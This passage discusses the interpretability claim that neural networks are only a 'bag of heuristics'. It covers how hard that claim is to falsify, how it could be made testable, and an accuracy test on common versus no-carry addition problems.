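Some people go much further than Nikankin and colleagues and suggest that a neural network is only a bag of heuristics. On this view, each layer applies many simple functions learned from the training data, later layers build on their outputs, and long chains of these functions produce what looks like general reasoning.

The claim that a model uses a bag of heuristics is difficult to disprove. Without a limit on the number of heuristics, we can break any calculation into them, including school addition, where "6 + 9 ends in 5" would be one heuristic and "add 1 if there is a carry" another. The claim would then be compatible with whatever researchers found inside a model. Defenders reply that it does make one real prediction, that people will be able to understand the pieces. But people could understand every piece and still not understand the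 whole, as can happen with a computer chip built from millions of simple logic gates.

The claim that a model uses a bag of heuristics would be testable if its defenders set limits in advance on how much the heuristics interact. For example, they might say that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others, or that only a small amount of information passes between them. Nikankin and colleagues' version of the claim for arithmetic is already partly testable, because it specifies types of rule and which neurons should matter for a given sum.

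A successful search for heuristics could still mislead, because simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures. A researcher who tests whether neurons respond to numbers in a certain range, or with a certain remainder, will mostly find neurons that fit those descriptions. A test that doesn't depend on labelling the parts would help.

One option is to test whether a model's accuracy depends on how common a sum is or on how many steps it takes. A model that relies on rules picked up from text should do best on sums that people often write, even ones like 25 + 75, which has two carries. If the model follows a general procedure, it should be at least as accurate on 31 + 42, which has no carries. If both factors affect accuracy, the model may be using a general procedure for most sums and memorised answers for familiar ones.
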